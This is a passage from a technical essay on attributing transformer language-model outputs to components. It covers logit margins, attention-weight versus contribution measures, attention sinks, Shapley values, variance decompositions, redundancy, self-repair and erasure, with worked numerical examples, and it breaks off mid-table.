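Removals often cause such shifts because they shorten the stream. The final norm then divides by a smaller number, and all the logits move together. Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin, the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. He compared the two measures while removing larger and larger sets of components:

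| Model | Logit of the predicted token | Raw logit and margin disagree on direction (median) | Same, worst set size | Steps where removing more lowered the raw damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 12.3 | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-2 | −77.8 | 39% | 45% | 4 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% | 0 |

The margin had no such steps in any of the four models. In raw logits, the ratio of the actual drop to the predicted drop was negative for the released GPT-2, because removing the components credited with raising the predicted token's logit raised it further.

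GPT-2's very negative logits help explain why it is so vulnerable. If the divisor changes by 1 percent, a logit of −77.8 moves by about 0.8 (ignoring the bias), while a difference of 3 logits between two tokens moves by only 0.03. The 49 percent error that Baroni and colleagues found was for the raw logit of the correct token, so some of it may come from shifts common to all tokens, and the error for a logit difference could be smaller.

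Oskin's claim that a negative ratio is impossible is too strong, because removing Head A in the two-number example raised even the logit difference. Taking the difference cancels a shift common to both logits, but not a change of scale. If the divisor halves, logits of 12 and 9 become 24 and 18, and their difference doubles from 3 to 6. Neither a common shift nor a positive rescaling can reorder the tokens, so neither affects a test of whether the model's top choice changes.

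Using the strongest rival also avoids comparing against the wrong token. Suppose "Mary", "John" and "the" have logits of 10, 8 and 7, and a removal changes them to 9, 5 and 8. The lead of "Mary" over "John" grows from 2 to 4, but its lead over the strongest rival, which is now "the", shrinks from 2 to 1. However, a direct sum needs two fixed tokens, so if the strongest rival changes, the contributions before and after the removal refer to different directions and can't be compared term by term.

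### Attention, length and direction

Measuring a logit difference requires choosing a pair of answers. To describe what an attention head gathers without choosing a pair, researchers usually compare the source tokens by their attention weights, by the lengths of the vectors that come from them, or by both the lengths and directions of those vectors.

The simplest measure is the attention weight $a_{ij}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head adds up transformed vectors, so a token with a large weight can contribute very little if its transformed vector is short. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} v_j \rVert$, where $v_j$ is the source vector after multiplication by the head's value and output matrices.

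They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors from that token are short. The rank correlation between the token's attention weight and its vector's length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the attention weights did not show.

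Length still leaves out direction, since two long vectors can point in opposite ways and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore project each weighted vector onto the head's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Each token's weight is the product of its attention weight, its relative length and the cosine, which measures how closely its direction agrees with the output's. These products add up to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative product. For comparisons between heads, the combined output of all the heads in a layer replaces $o_i$.

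The three measures disagree most about attention sinks, which are positions that receive much of many heads' attention regardless of the text. The sink is usually the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when no position is relevant. In one of the Qwen3-4B heads that Gao and Gao studied, the first position received 91 percent of the attention when the prompt contained no repeated label to copy.

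Take a head that attends to a sink and two words:

| Token | Attention | Vector | Weighted vector | Share by attention | Share by length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | 80% | 20% | −10% |
| "Mary" | 0.1 | (4, 3) | (0.4, 0.3) | 10% | 50% | 65% |
| "store" | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 10% | 30% | 45% |

The sink has most of the total when measured by attention, a small share when measured by length, and a slightly negative share when direction is included. As with the autoencoder features, none of these is a share of an answer. The sink's share of an answer would be −100 percent if the network scored the answer along the first coordinate, and zero if it used the second.

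Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the vectors of the highest-ranked ones to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best at every removal rate, followed by the length-based measures and then attention alone. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. But the ranking ignored the signs of the contribution weights, and the main tests left the sinks in place because removing them does disproportionate damage. The results are good evidence for using direction with ordinary tokens, but they provide little evidence about whether a negative weight on a sink means what it appears to mean.

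A separate experiment examined the sinks in Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's vectors have a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. When the researchers gradually shrank the first token's vectors to zero, the model's predictions steadily got worse. They conclude that sinks cancel the drift that builds up when a head gives a little attention to many irrelevant words.

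Gao and Gao found a compatible result in Qwen3-4B. Setting the first position's value to zero in the layers that retrieve labels raised the loss by 0.33 nats when no label repeated, and had no measurable effect when labels did repeat. Zeroing the second position's value had no effect in either case. Both experiments show that the sink's vector matters, but not that it matters because it opposes the other tokens. It could also matter because later layers have come to depend on the nearly constant vector it supplies.

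Normalisation also contributes to attention sinks. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's residual stream grew to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's length stayed between about 300 and 500. Yet the proportion of heads giving the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 percent, so most of the sink behaviour doesn't depend on the unusual length.

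A token's contribution weight can also change sign without any change in its vector. In the table above, suppose the sink's attention rises to 0.9 and each word's falls to 0.05. The head's output moves from (0.2, 0.6) to (−0.025, 0.3), which gives it a small component in the direction of the sink's vector. The sink's contribution weight therefore goes from −10 to +6 percent.

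## What happens to shares when factors interact?

An attention head multiplies the attention it gives a word by what it copies from that word. Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.2 on one prompt and 0.6 on another. At full attention, the vector it copies would add 5 logits on the first prompt and 10 on the second. The head's contribution rises from 0.2 × 5 = 1 logit to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A researcher can try to divide this 5-logit rise between the two factors by changing one at a time, but each factor's share depends on which one changes first.

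| Order | Credit to attention | Credit to the copied score | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention changes first | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 40% |
| Attention changes last | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 80% |

Changing only attention adds 2 logits, and changing only the score adds 1. The other 2 logits are the interaction. They appear only when both factors change, and the factor that changes last gets all the credit for them.

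The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Logarithms turn products into sums, so this example has no interaction on a logarithmic scale. Attention tripled and the score doubled, so attention's share is ln 3 / ln 6 = 61 percent, whichever factor changes first. But components add their contributions to the residual stream in logits, and a negative contribution has no logarithm, so a logarithmic scale can rarely be used.

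### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, averages a factor's credit over all the orders. Attention gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 logits and the score gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the shares are 60 and 40 percent. For a set $N$ of $n$ factors, the credit of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

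where $v(S)$ is the output when the factors in $S$ have their new values and the rest keep their old ones. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ change before $i$ does.

Researchers often justify this formula by the axioms it satisfies. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, a study of a popular method that applies Shapley values to a model's input features, list three:

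1. Symmetry: two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same credit.
2. Efficiency: the credits add up to the total change.
3. Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, a factor's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

These three axioms alone would also allow a rule that splits the total equally among the factors regardless of what they do, which here would give each one 2.5 logits. A fourth axiom rules this out by requiring that any factor that never changes the output gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

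The axioms split the 2 joint logits equally between attention and the score. Additivity lets us treat the rise as three separate outputs: 2 logits from attention alone, 1 from the score alone, and 2 that require both. The first output goes to attention and the second to the score. The two factors have identical roles in the third, so symmetry gives each of them 1 logit. An experiment can show that 2 logits require both factors, but no experiment could confirm the equal split, which comes from the symmetry axiom. A researcher could instead divide the joint logits in proportion to each factor's separate effect, which would give attention 67 percent of the rise. That rule breaks additivity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no fact about the head rules it out.

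The Shapley value also depends on the reference value. If attention and the score both start at zero, changing only one of them has no effect. All 6 logits then come from changing both together, so each factor gets 50 percent, whatever their final values are.

The number of combinations is another problem, since $n$ factors have $2^n$ of them. The 26 heads of the name-task circuit would have about 67 million, so researchers usually test a sample. Herren and colleagues show that if factors interact only in pairs, it is enough to test the combinations that contain no factors, one factor, all but one, or all of them. For six factors, that is 14 combinations instead of 64.

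### Interactions measured from the average

Measuring from an average changes the size of the interaction. Functional ANOVA extends the analysis of variance that Song and Zhong used for position and context by adding a term for every combination of factors. With two factors it is

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + f_1 + f_2 + f_{12}$$

where $f_\varnothing$ is the average output, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the factors' separate effects relative to that average, and $f_{12}$ is whatever remains.

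Suppose the two attention weights in the example are equally common, the two scores are equally common, and weights and scores vary independently. The four possible outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. When attention is 0.6, the average output is 4.5, so attention's separate effect is +1.5. When the score is 10, the average output is 4, so the score's separate effect is +1. The second prompt has both, and its output is 6, which leaves 6 − 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for the interaction. That is only 17 percent of the 3 logits by which the second prompt's output exceeds the average, whereas the interaction was 40 percent of the rise from the first prompt to the second.

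Herren and colleagues show that when factors are independent, the Shapley value relative to the average is a factor's separate effect plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. With three factors,

$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12\,(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13\, f_{123}$$

In the two-factor example, attention gets 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 logits and the score gets 1.25, or 58 and 42 percent.

Factors in text are often correlated, which complicates the decomposition. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that also works for dependent factors, provided each factor, such as a choice between names, has a fixed set of possible values. The decomposition is unique if every combination of values occurs. If some combinations never occur, several decompositions can fit, and the researchers prefer the simplest one,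 with few high-order interactions. This preference is sensible, but it makes the shares depend partly on a convention again.

### The name task is nearly additive

The name-task measurements give Shapley values for the position and token signals, with the inverted signals as the reference. Restoring the original position signal adds 4.93 logits when the token signal is inverted and 4.54 when it is original, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.735. Restoring the original token signal adds 2.17 logits when the position signal is inverted and 1.78 when it is original, for an average of 1.975. The two Shapley values add up to 6.71 logits, the whole difference between −3.16 with both signals inverted and 3.55 with both original.

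Position therefore gets 71 percent and the token 29 percent. Depending on the order, position's share would be 73 or 68 percent, a much smaller range than the 40 to 80 percent in the product example. The interaction is only −0.39 logits, so it hardly matters how we divide it.

Averaging over the orders does not correct unequal reference values. With random names as the token's reference and the inverted signal as position's, the Shapley values are 1.035 for the token and 4.475 for position. Position's share is 81 percent, about the same as the 80 percent calculated earlier without averaging.

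The −0.39 is also an average, so positive and negative interactions could cancel out. That makes it weaker evidence that the signals nearly add in any particular sentence.

### Queries, keys and values

Interactions are harder to avoid inside a head, because the values matter only as far as the queries and keys direct attention to them. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide each head's importance among its queries, keys and values. The researchers computed the head's output for all eight combinations of taking each of the three from one of two contrasting prompts. They scored each output by how far it pointed in the direction that separates the correct answer from the wrong one. They found this direction by running the two answer words through the model on their own and subtracting the resulting vectors.

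If $S_{QK}$ is the score with the original prompt's queries and keys but the other prompt's values, and so on, the queries' credit is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13\,(S_Q - S_\varnothing) + \tfrac16\,(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16\,(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13\,(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

On the name task in GPT-2 small, queries received most of the credit in the name mover heads, and keys received most of it in the S-inhibition heads. The result for the name movers fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing their queries.

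The second result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues traced the position signal into the S-inhibition heads through their values. But Saurez and colleagues scored only what a head writes directly toward the answer, which is a small part of what an S-inhibition head does. The keys could dominate that part without dominating the head's total effect.

Shares like these also can't show how the queries, keys and values work together. If a head writes the answer only when all three come from the original prompt, each gets a third of the credit. The shares would be the same for a head where each adds the same amount regardless of the other two. Readers could tell these heads apart from the eight scores, so it would be useful to publish them along with the shares.

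### The same product in two groupings

Some methods avoid testing combinations by passing credit backward from the output through the network, one operation at a time. The method by Chen and colleagues does this, as does a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the credit for a multiplication equally between the two inputs.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP can give different credits to two networks that compute the same function. Its example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first and then by 4, the 4 receives half the total, which is 12. The other 12 goes to the product of 2 and 3 and is split evenly between them. Multiplying 3 by 4 first instead gives 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. The Shapley values in the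 last row are a new calculation for comparison.

| Method | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 | Credit to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value, starting from zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley value avoids this problem because it uses only the output for each combination of factors, and these outputs are the same in both networks. It still depends on what the researcher counts as a factor. If we treat the product of 2 and 3 as one factor, that factor gets 12 and the number 4 gets the other 12.

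You et al. also tested AttnLRP on two small image classifiers whose attention layer had no softmax. Without softmax, the layer just multiplies the query, key and value matrices, and the result is the same however the multiplications are grouped. The two classifiers grouped them differently but had the same weights and computed the same function, yet AttnLRP's pixel credits for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard transformers apply softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. suggest that standard attention may have the same problem, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

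An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and assigns the whole contribution to the values. When the head in the first example contributes 6 logits, AttnLRP assigns 3 of them to the attention weights and CP-LRP assigns none. Splitting a head's output by source token uses the same convention as CP-LRP.

The researchers compared both variants with the effect of removing one word at a time from film reviews, using the language model BERT. On short sentences, CP-LRP's credits correlated at 0.52 with these effects and AttnLRP's at 0.22. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. attribute much of the difference on short sentences to errors AttnLRP makes when it passes credit back through softmax. A method can do better by leaving out a step it would have calculated badly, so CP-LRP's higher correlation doesn't mean that attention contributed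 nothing.

### Variance shares and causes

Biologists have long argued over a similar problem, how to divide a trait between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared it to building a wall. When both men are bricklayers, we can credit each with the number of bricks he laid. When one man is the bricklayer and his partner only prepares mortar, comparing the volume of brick with the volume of mortar tells us nothing sensible about who contributed more. An attention head resembles the second case because its output depends on both the attention and the vectors it copies, and is zero if either is zero.

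The usual solution is to divide a population's variation in a trait instead of an individual's trait. Lewontin objected that this changes the question. He called a variance share a local analysis because it depends on which genes and environments the population contains. Even the variance credited to the environment depends on which genes are common, so the calculation doesn't separate the two causes.

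In the product example, removing a source of variation can also increase the total variance. The outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and their variance is 3.5. Attention accounts for 2.25 of it (64 percent), the copied score for 1 (29 percent) and the interaction for 0.25 (7 percent). Although the score accounts for 29 percent of the variance, fixing it at 10 gives outputs of 2 and 6 and raises the variance to 4. Fixing it at 5 gives outputs of 1 and 3 and lowers the variance to 1. Lewontin made the same point about sources of variation using hypothetical plots of genes and environments.

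He also warned against using variance shares to predict the effects of interventions. Even when genes account for all of the variation in a trait, a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely. For example, some inherited metabolic disorders are treatable.

Others reply that variance shares are still useful for describing a particular population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes a widely accepted view that it makes no sense to credit an individual's trait more to genes than to environment, but that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* defends such analyses on the grounds that they show how much each cause contributes to differences between individuals. For example, knowing how cholesterol blocks arteries doesn't tell us how much of the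 real-world variation in heart disease comes from cholesterol. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* notes that breeders use one measure of heritability to predict how a trait will respond to selection, but considers it a common mistake to treat heritability as a property of the trait.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

Variance shares can be used for language models as long as the researcher states which prompts make up the population. *Diversity and its causes* raises the remaining problem of whether to use a uniform distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. The same network could have different variance shares on the name-task sentences and on ordinary text.

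Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, goes further than Lewontin and argues that variance shares can mislead even without interactions. In his invented example, the effects of fertiliser and breed on plant height add together, and the choice of fertiliser accounts for 97 percent of the variance and the choice of breed for the rest. A farmer might still gain more from changing the breed. Switching every plant to the best breed adds 5 units to the average height, while a small improvement in the mix of fertilisers adds 3. With a larger improvement in the fertilisers and a smaller one in the breeds, fertiliser adds 7.5 units and breed adds 2.5.

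Northcott concludes that a cause has a strength only relative to a stated alternative. Once we state the alternative, he thinks we can divide credit even for a single plant's height, though no division is uniquely correct. If the alternative is the absence of a cause, genes and environment each get credit for the whole height, since the plant needs both to grow. For a transformer, this means a share of a single output can be meaningful if the researcher states the reference values, but different reference values can give a different, equally valid share.

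### Three mechanisms that change along a list

A network can also change how much it relies on each factor from one input to the next. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies had found that models locate the answer by its position in the list, but the clearest evidence came from lists of only two or three items. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 and found three mechanisms:

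- The positional mechanism looks up the answer by its item's place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, "Tim", to find the word that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word, "tea".

On an ordinary prompt all three lead to "tea". To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at its last token into the run on the first prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

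| What the copied vector carries | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second item | jam |
| Question word: "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The copied vector might have contained the answer "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that was missing from the first prompt. The model didn't output "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. This is good evidence that the earlier vector contains a pointer, which the model can't follow when the word is missing.

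The main test covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. The pattern was similar throughout. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 items, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms accounted for many of the rest. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but these were usually close to the position that the copied vector indicated, which suggests that the model represents position less precisely in the middle.

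To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the candidate answer in item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single item by a weight that also depends on its place.

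The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, their genres and their instruments. They tested all 8,000 combinations of the three places, with 150 patches for each, and set some combinations aside for evaluation. They scored the predicted probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical to the model's, and the formula averaged 0.95. Putting all the probability on the positional answer scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all 20 candidates as equally likely.

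That comparison makes position look less important than it is, because the 0.44 comes from assuming that the model always knows the exact position. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The 0.95 measures how well the formula matches probabilities averaged over 150 runs, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers.

The mixture also depends on which of an item's three words the question asks for:

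| Terms in the formula | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Leaving out the lexical term makes almost no difference when the question asks about an item's first word, but a large difference when it asks about the last. The reverse is true of the reflexive term. This is probably because a transformer reads from left to right. The vector at an item's first word can't contain information about the words after it, so the model needs another way to find the first word when asked about it.

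The terms also interact. For the first word, leaving out the positional term lowers the score by 0.28 and leaving out the reflexive term lowers it by 0.26, but leaving out both lowers it by 0.83, which is 0.29 more than the sum of the separate drops. Any share of the formula's accuracy would therefore depend on how one divides that extra 0.29 between the two terms.

Adding filler sentences between the items in another task weakened the lexical mechanism, and the positional one determined slightly more of the answers. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first item.

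### One average for many inputs

An average share can be far from the share for every input it covers. Suppose the positional mechanism determines 95 percent of the answers for the first two and last two items of a 20-item list, and 20 percent for the 16 items in the middle. The average is 35 percent, but no item has a share close to that. The average would also change if the lists were shorter, even if the model still treated the beginning, middle and end the same way.

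The 20 percent in the middle of the list is the share of prompts on which the model gave the positional answer. Position may have decided one prompt in five and had little influence on the others, or it may have had a moderate influence on every prompt but seldom been strong enough to determine the answer. The logits on individual prompts could distinguish these cases, but a count of answers can't.

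The same uncertainty applies to position's 71 percent share on the name task. Position might have a share near 71 percent in every sentence, or it might have all the credit in half of the sentences and 41 percent in the other half. If the total effect were the same in every sentence, the average Shapley values would be 4.735 and 1.975 logits in both cases. Telling these cases apart would require the measurements for each sentence, or at least separate averages for different templates and name orders.

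## Do shares predict what happens when something is removed?

Removing a component that supplies 30 percent of a logit difference may not reduce that difference by 30 percent. Later components recompute their outputs after the removal, so the loss can be larger or smaller than the component's share, or the difference can increase. The share would roughly predict the loss if every other component's output stayed the same.

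To check this on his main model, Oskin ranked the components at one position by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit and removed the top 4, 16 or 64. The logit fell by 42, 50 and 47 percent of the removed components' total contribution. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are gone. Some of the shortfall may instead come from the final norm, which scales up a positive logit when the residual stream gets shorter.

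Gao and Gao similarly predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers of Qwen3-4B would cut the correct label's lead of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The lead fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. This result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect.

The difference between a component's share and the effect of removing it depends on how the components are connected. In the invented examples below, A and B are attention heads and all amounts are in logits.

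| Arrangement | Direct credit to A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: each head writes 2 | +2, +2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Redundancy: a later MLP writes 4 if either head sends it a signal | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Compensation: A writes 4, and B writes 3 only when A is missing | +4, 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Erasure: A writes 4 and B deletes it | +4, −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
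| Relay: B turns A's signal into 4 logits | 0, +4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Direct credit predicts all three removals only for addition.

### Redundancy

When either of two heads is enough, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Removing both shows that the output depends on the pair. The Shapley value would give each head 2 of the 4 logits, an amount that neither single removal would reveal.

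Whether two heads are redundant also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose that without the two heads, a token's logit is 2 below its closest rival's, and that each head adds 3 to the difference, so the token leads by 4. With one head removed, the token still leads by 1 and the model still predicts it. With both removed, it is 2 behind and the prediction changes. The heads are redundant for the choice of token but not for the logit difference, which falls by 3 with each head removed.

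Redundancy can also hide parts of a circuit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which performs as well as the whole model, so a researcher who finds one could miss the other. To check for missing parts, they removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared how well each still performed. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 logits of the full model's performance, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

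A small increase in loss when a component is removed does not show that the component is redundant, because it may simply contribute little. Gao and Gao found about ninety "reader" heads in Qwen3-4B, which attend to the labels that match the new sentence and copy them. Removing any single reader raised the loss by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together raised it by 0.74. To test whether a few readers could replace the others, they removed seventeen of the twenty, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this increase only to 0.46. On prompts with symbol-like labels such as "foo" and "bar", it reduced the increase only from 0.50 to 0.44. The readers are therefore not interchangeable, and the seventeen seem to carry information that the other three lack.

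### Compensation

The name movers in GPT-2 small have the largest positive direct effects on the name task. Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had begun to copy the correct name. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the repeated name.

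Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. McGrath and colleagues then found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Researchers tested this on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Many late MLPs had been lowering the predicted token's logit, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. When the removed layer was in the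 middle of the network, the changes in later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

If the model compensated for 70 percent of every component's direct contribution after its removal, shares would still help predict the effect of removing one. Each loss would be 30 percent of the direct contribution, and the ranking would stay the same. This was roughly true at layer 23 of this model, where a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation. The relationship was much weaker in early and late layers. Removing an early layer had a large total effect although its direct effect was close to zero, as happens when a component acts mainly through later ones.

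*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* looked at single heads on ordinary training text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the output doesn't lose when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the output by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between heads and, for the same head, from token to token. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some heads showed no clear correlation between their contribution and the drop in output when they were removed.

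Ranking heads by share can give the reverse of ranking them by the effect of removal, because later components may compensate more for losing one head than another. If one head contributes 3 logits and later components restore 70 percent of that when it is removed, removing it lowers the output by 0.9 logits. Removing a head that contributes 1 logit with no compensation lowers the output by 1.0, so the head with three times the share appears slightly less important.

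The paper argues that this is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. A percentage share is more vulnerable because it depends on the size of the measured effect.

Part of the compensation comes from the change in the final norm, and part comes from a small number of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the researchers examined tokens on which the head they removed had an unusually large effect. In more than 40 percent of these cases, a single neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of tokens.

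The researchers speculate that many components work by reducing whatever error remains in the current prediction, so a later head would do a job only if no earlier head had already done it. In support of this, when they gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. But they noticed no such compensation for induction heads, so the idea may apply only to some kinds of work.

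Compensation also makes it unclear which layers are responsible for an effect. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the layer that produced the effect in the intact network or the layers that would have replaced it. Direct attribution credits the layer that produced the effect, while a removal test measures what the network loses without that layer, which also depends on how much the other layers compensate.

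### Erasure

A residual stream has limited room, so a network may benefit from deleting information that later layers no longer need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced a case of this in a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $h$ remained in the residual stream $x$ at each later point:

$$\frac{x \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

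A value of 1 means the whole output is still there, and 0 means it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the value stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output and together removed a median of 91 percent of it.

Opposite outputs alone would not prove erasure, because an earlier component could have caused both. The researchers therefore subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values. The six heads then mostly stopped opposing it, and the measure stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12.

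Direct logit attribution gives large opposite credits to a component that writes something and a component that deletes it. Janiak and colleagues compared these credits for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples. The correlation between the credit of the head that writes and the credit of the six heads that delete was −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61 percent of the first head's credit.

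The researchers then built four prompts on which the attribution is misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct attribution credits the first-layer head with a significant part of that difference. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its credit hardly changed. The same happened with "State" after a mention of a university in Michigan, with "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and with the double underscore that often follows "def" in Python code. Other heads with high credit on these prompts lost much of it when their input was replaced with unrelated text.

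The head therefore writes in a direction that favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, and later heads remove most of what it writes. Its credit is inflated both because it ignores this erasure and because it is measured from zero. If the credit were measured from the head's average output, it would be close to zero on these prompts even before any erasure. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers, which would reveal a constant contribution like this one. Their study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can mislead but not how often it does.

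When one head erases what another wrote, both can have very large shares even though their contributions cancel. If one head adds 5 to the logit difference, a second deletes that contribution and the rest of the network adds 2, their shares of the net total are 250, −250 and 100 percent. Removing the first head leaves the logit difference at 2, because the second then has nothing to delete. Removing only the second raises it to 7. The pair could still be important despite its net share of zero, since other components may have used the information before it was deleted.

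### What to put in place of a removed component

The effect of removing a factor depends on which of the three usual replacement values the researcher uses, although the examples so far treat removal as a single operation.

| Replacement | What it removes | What remains or enters |
|---|---|---|
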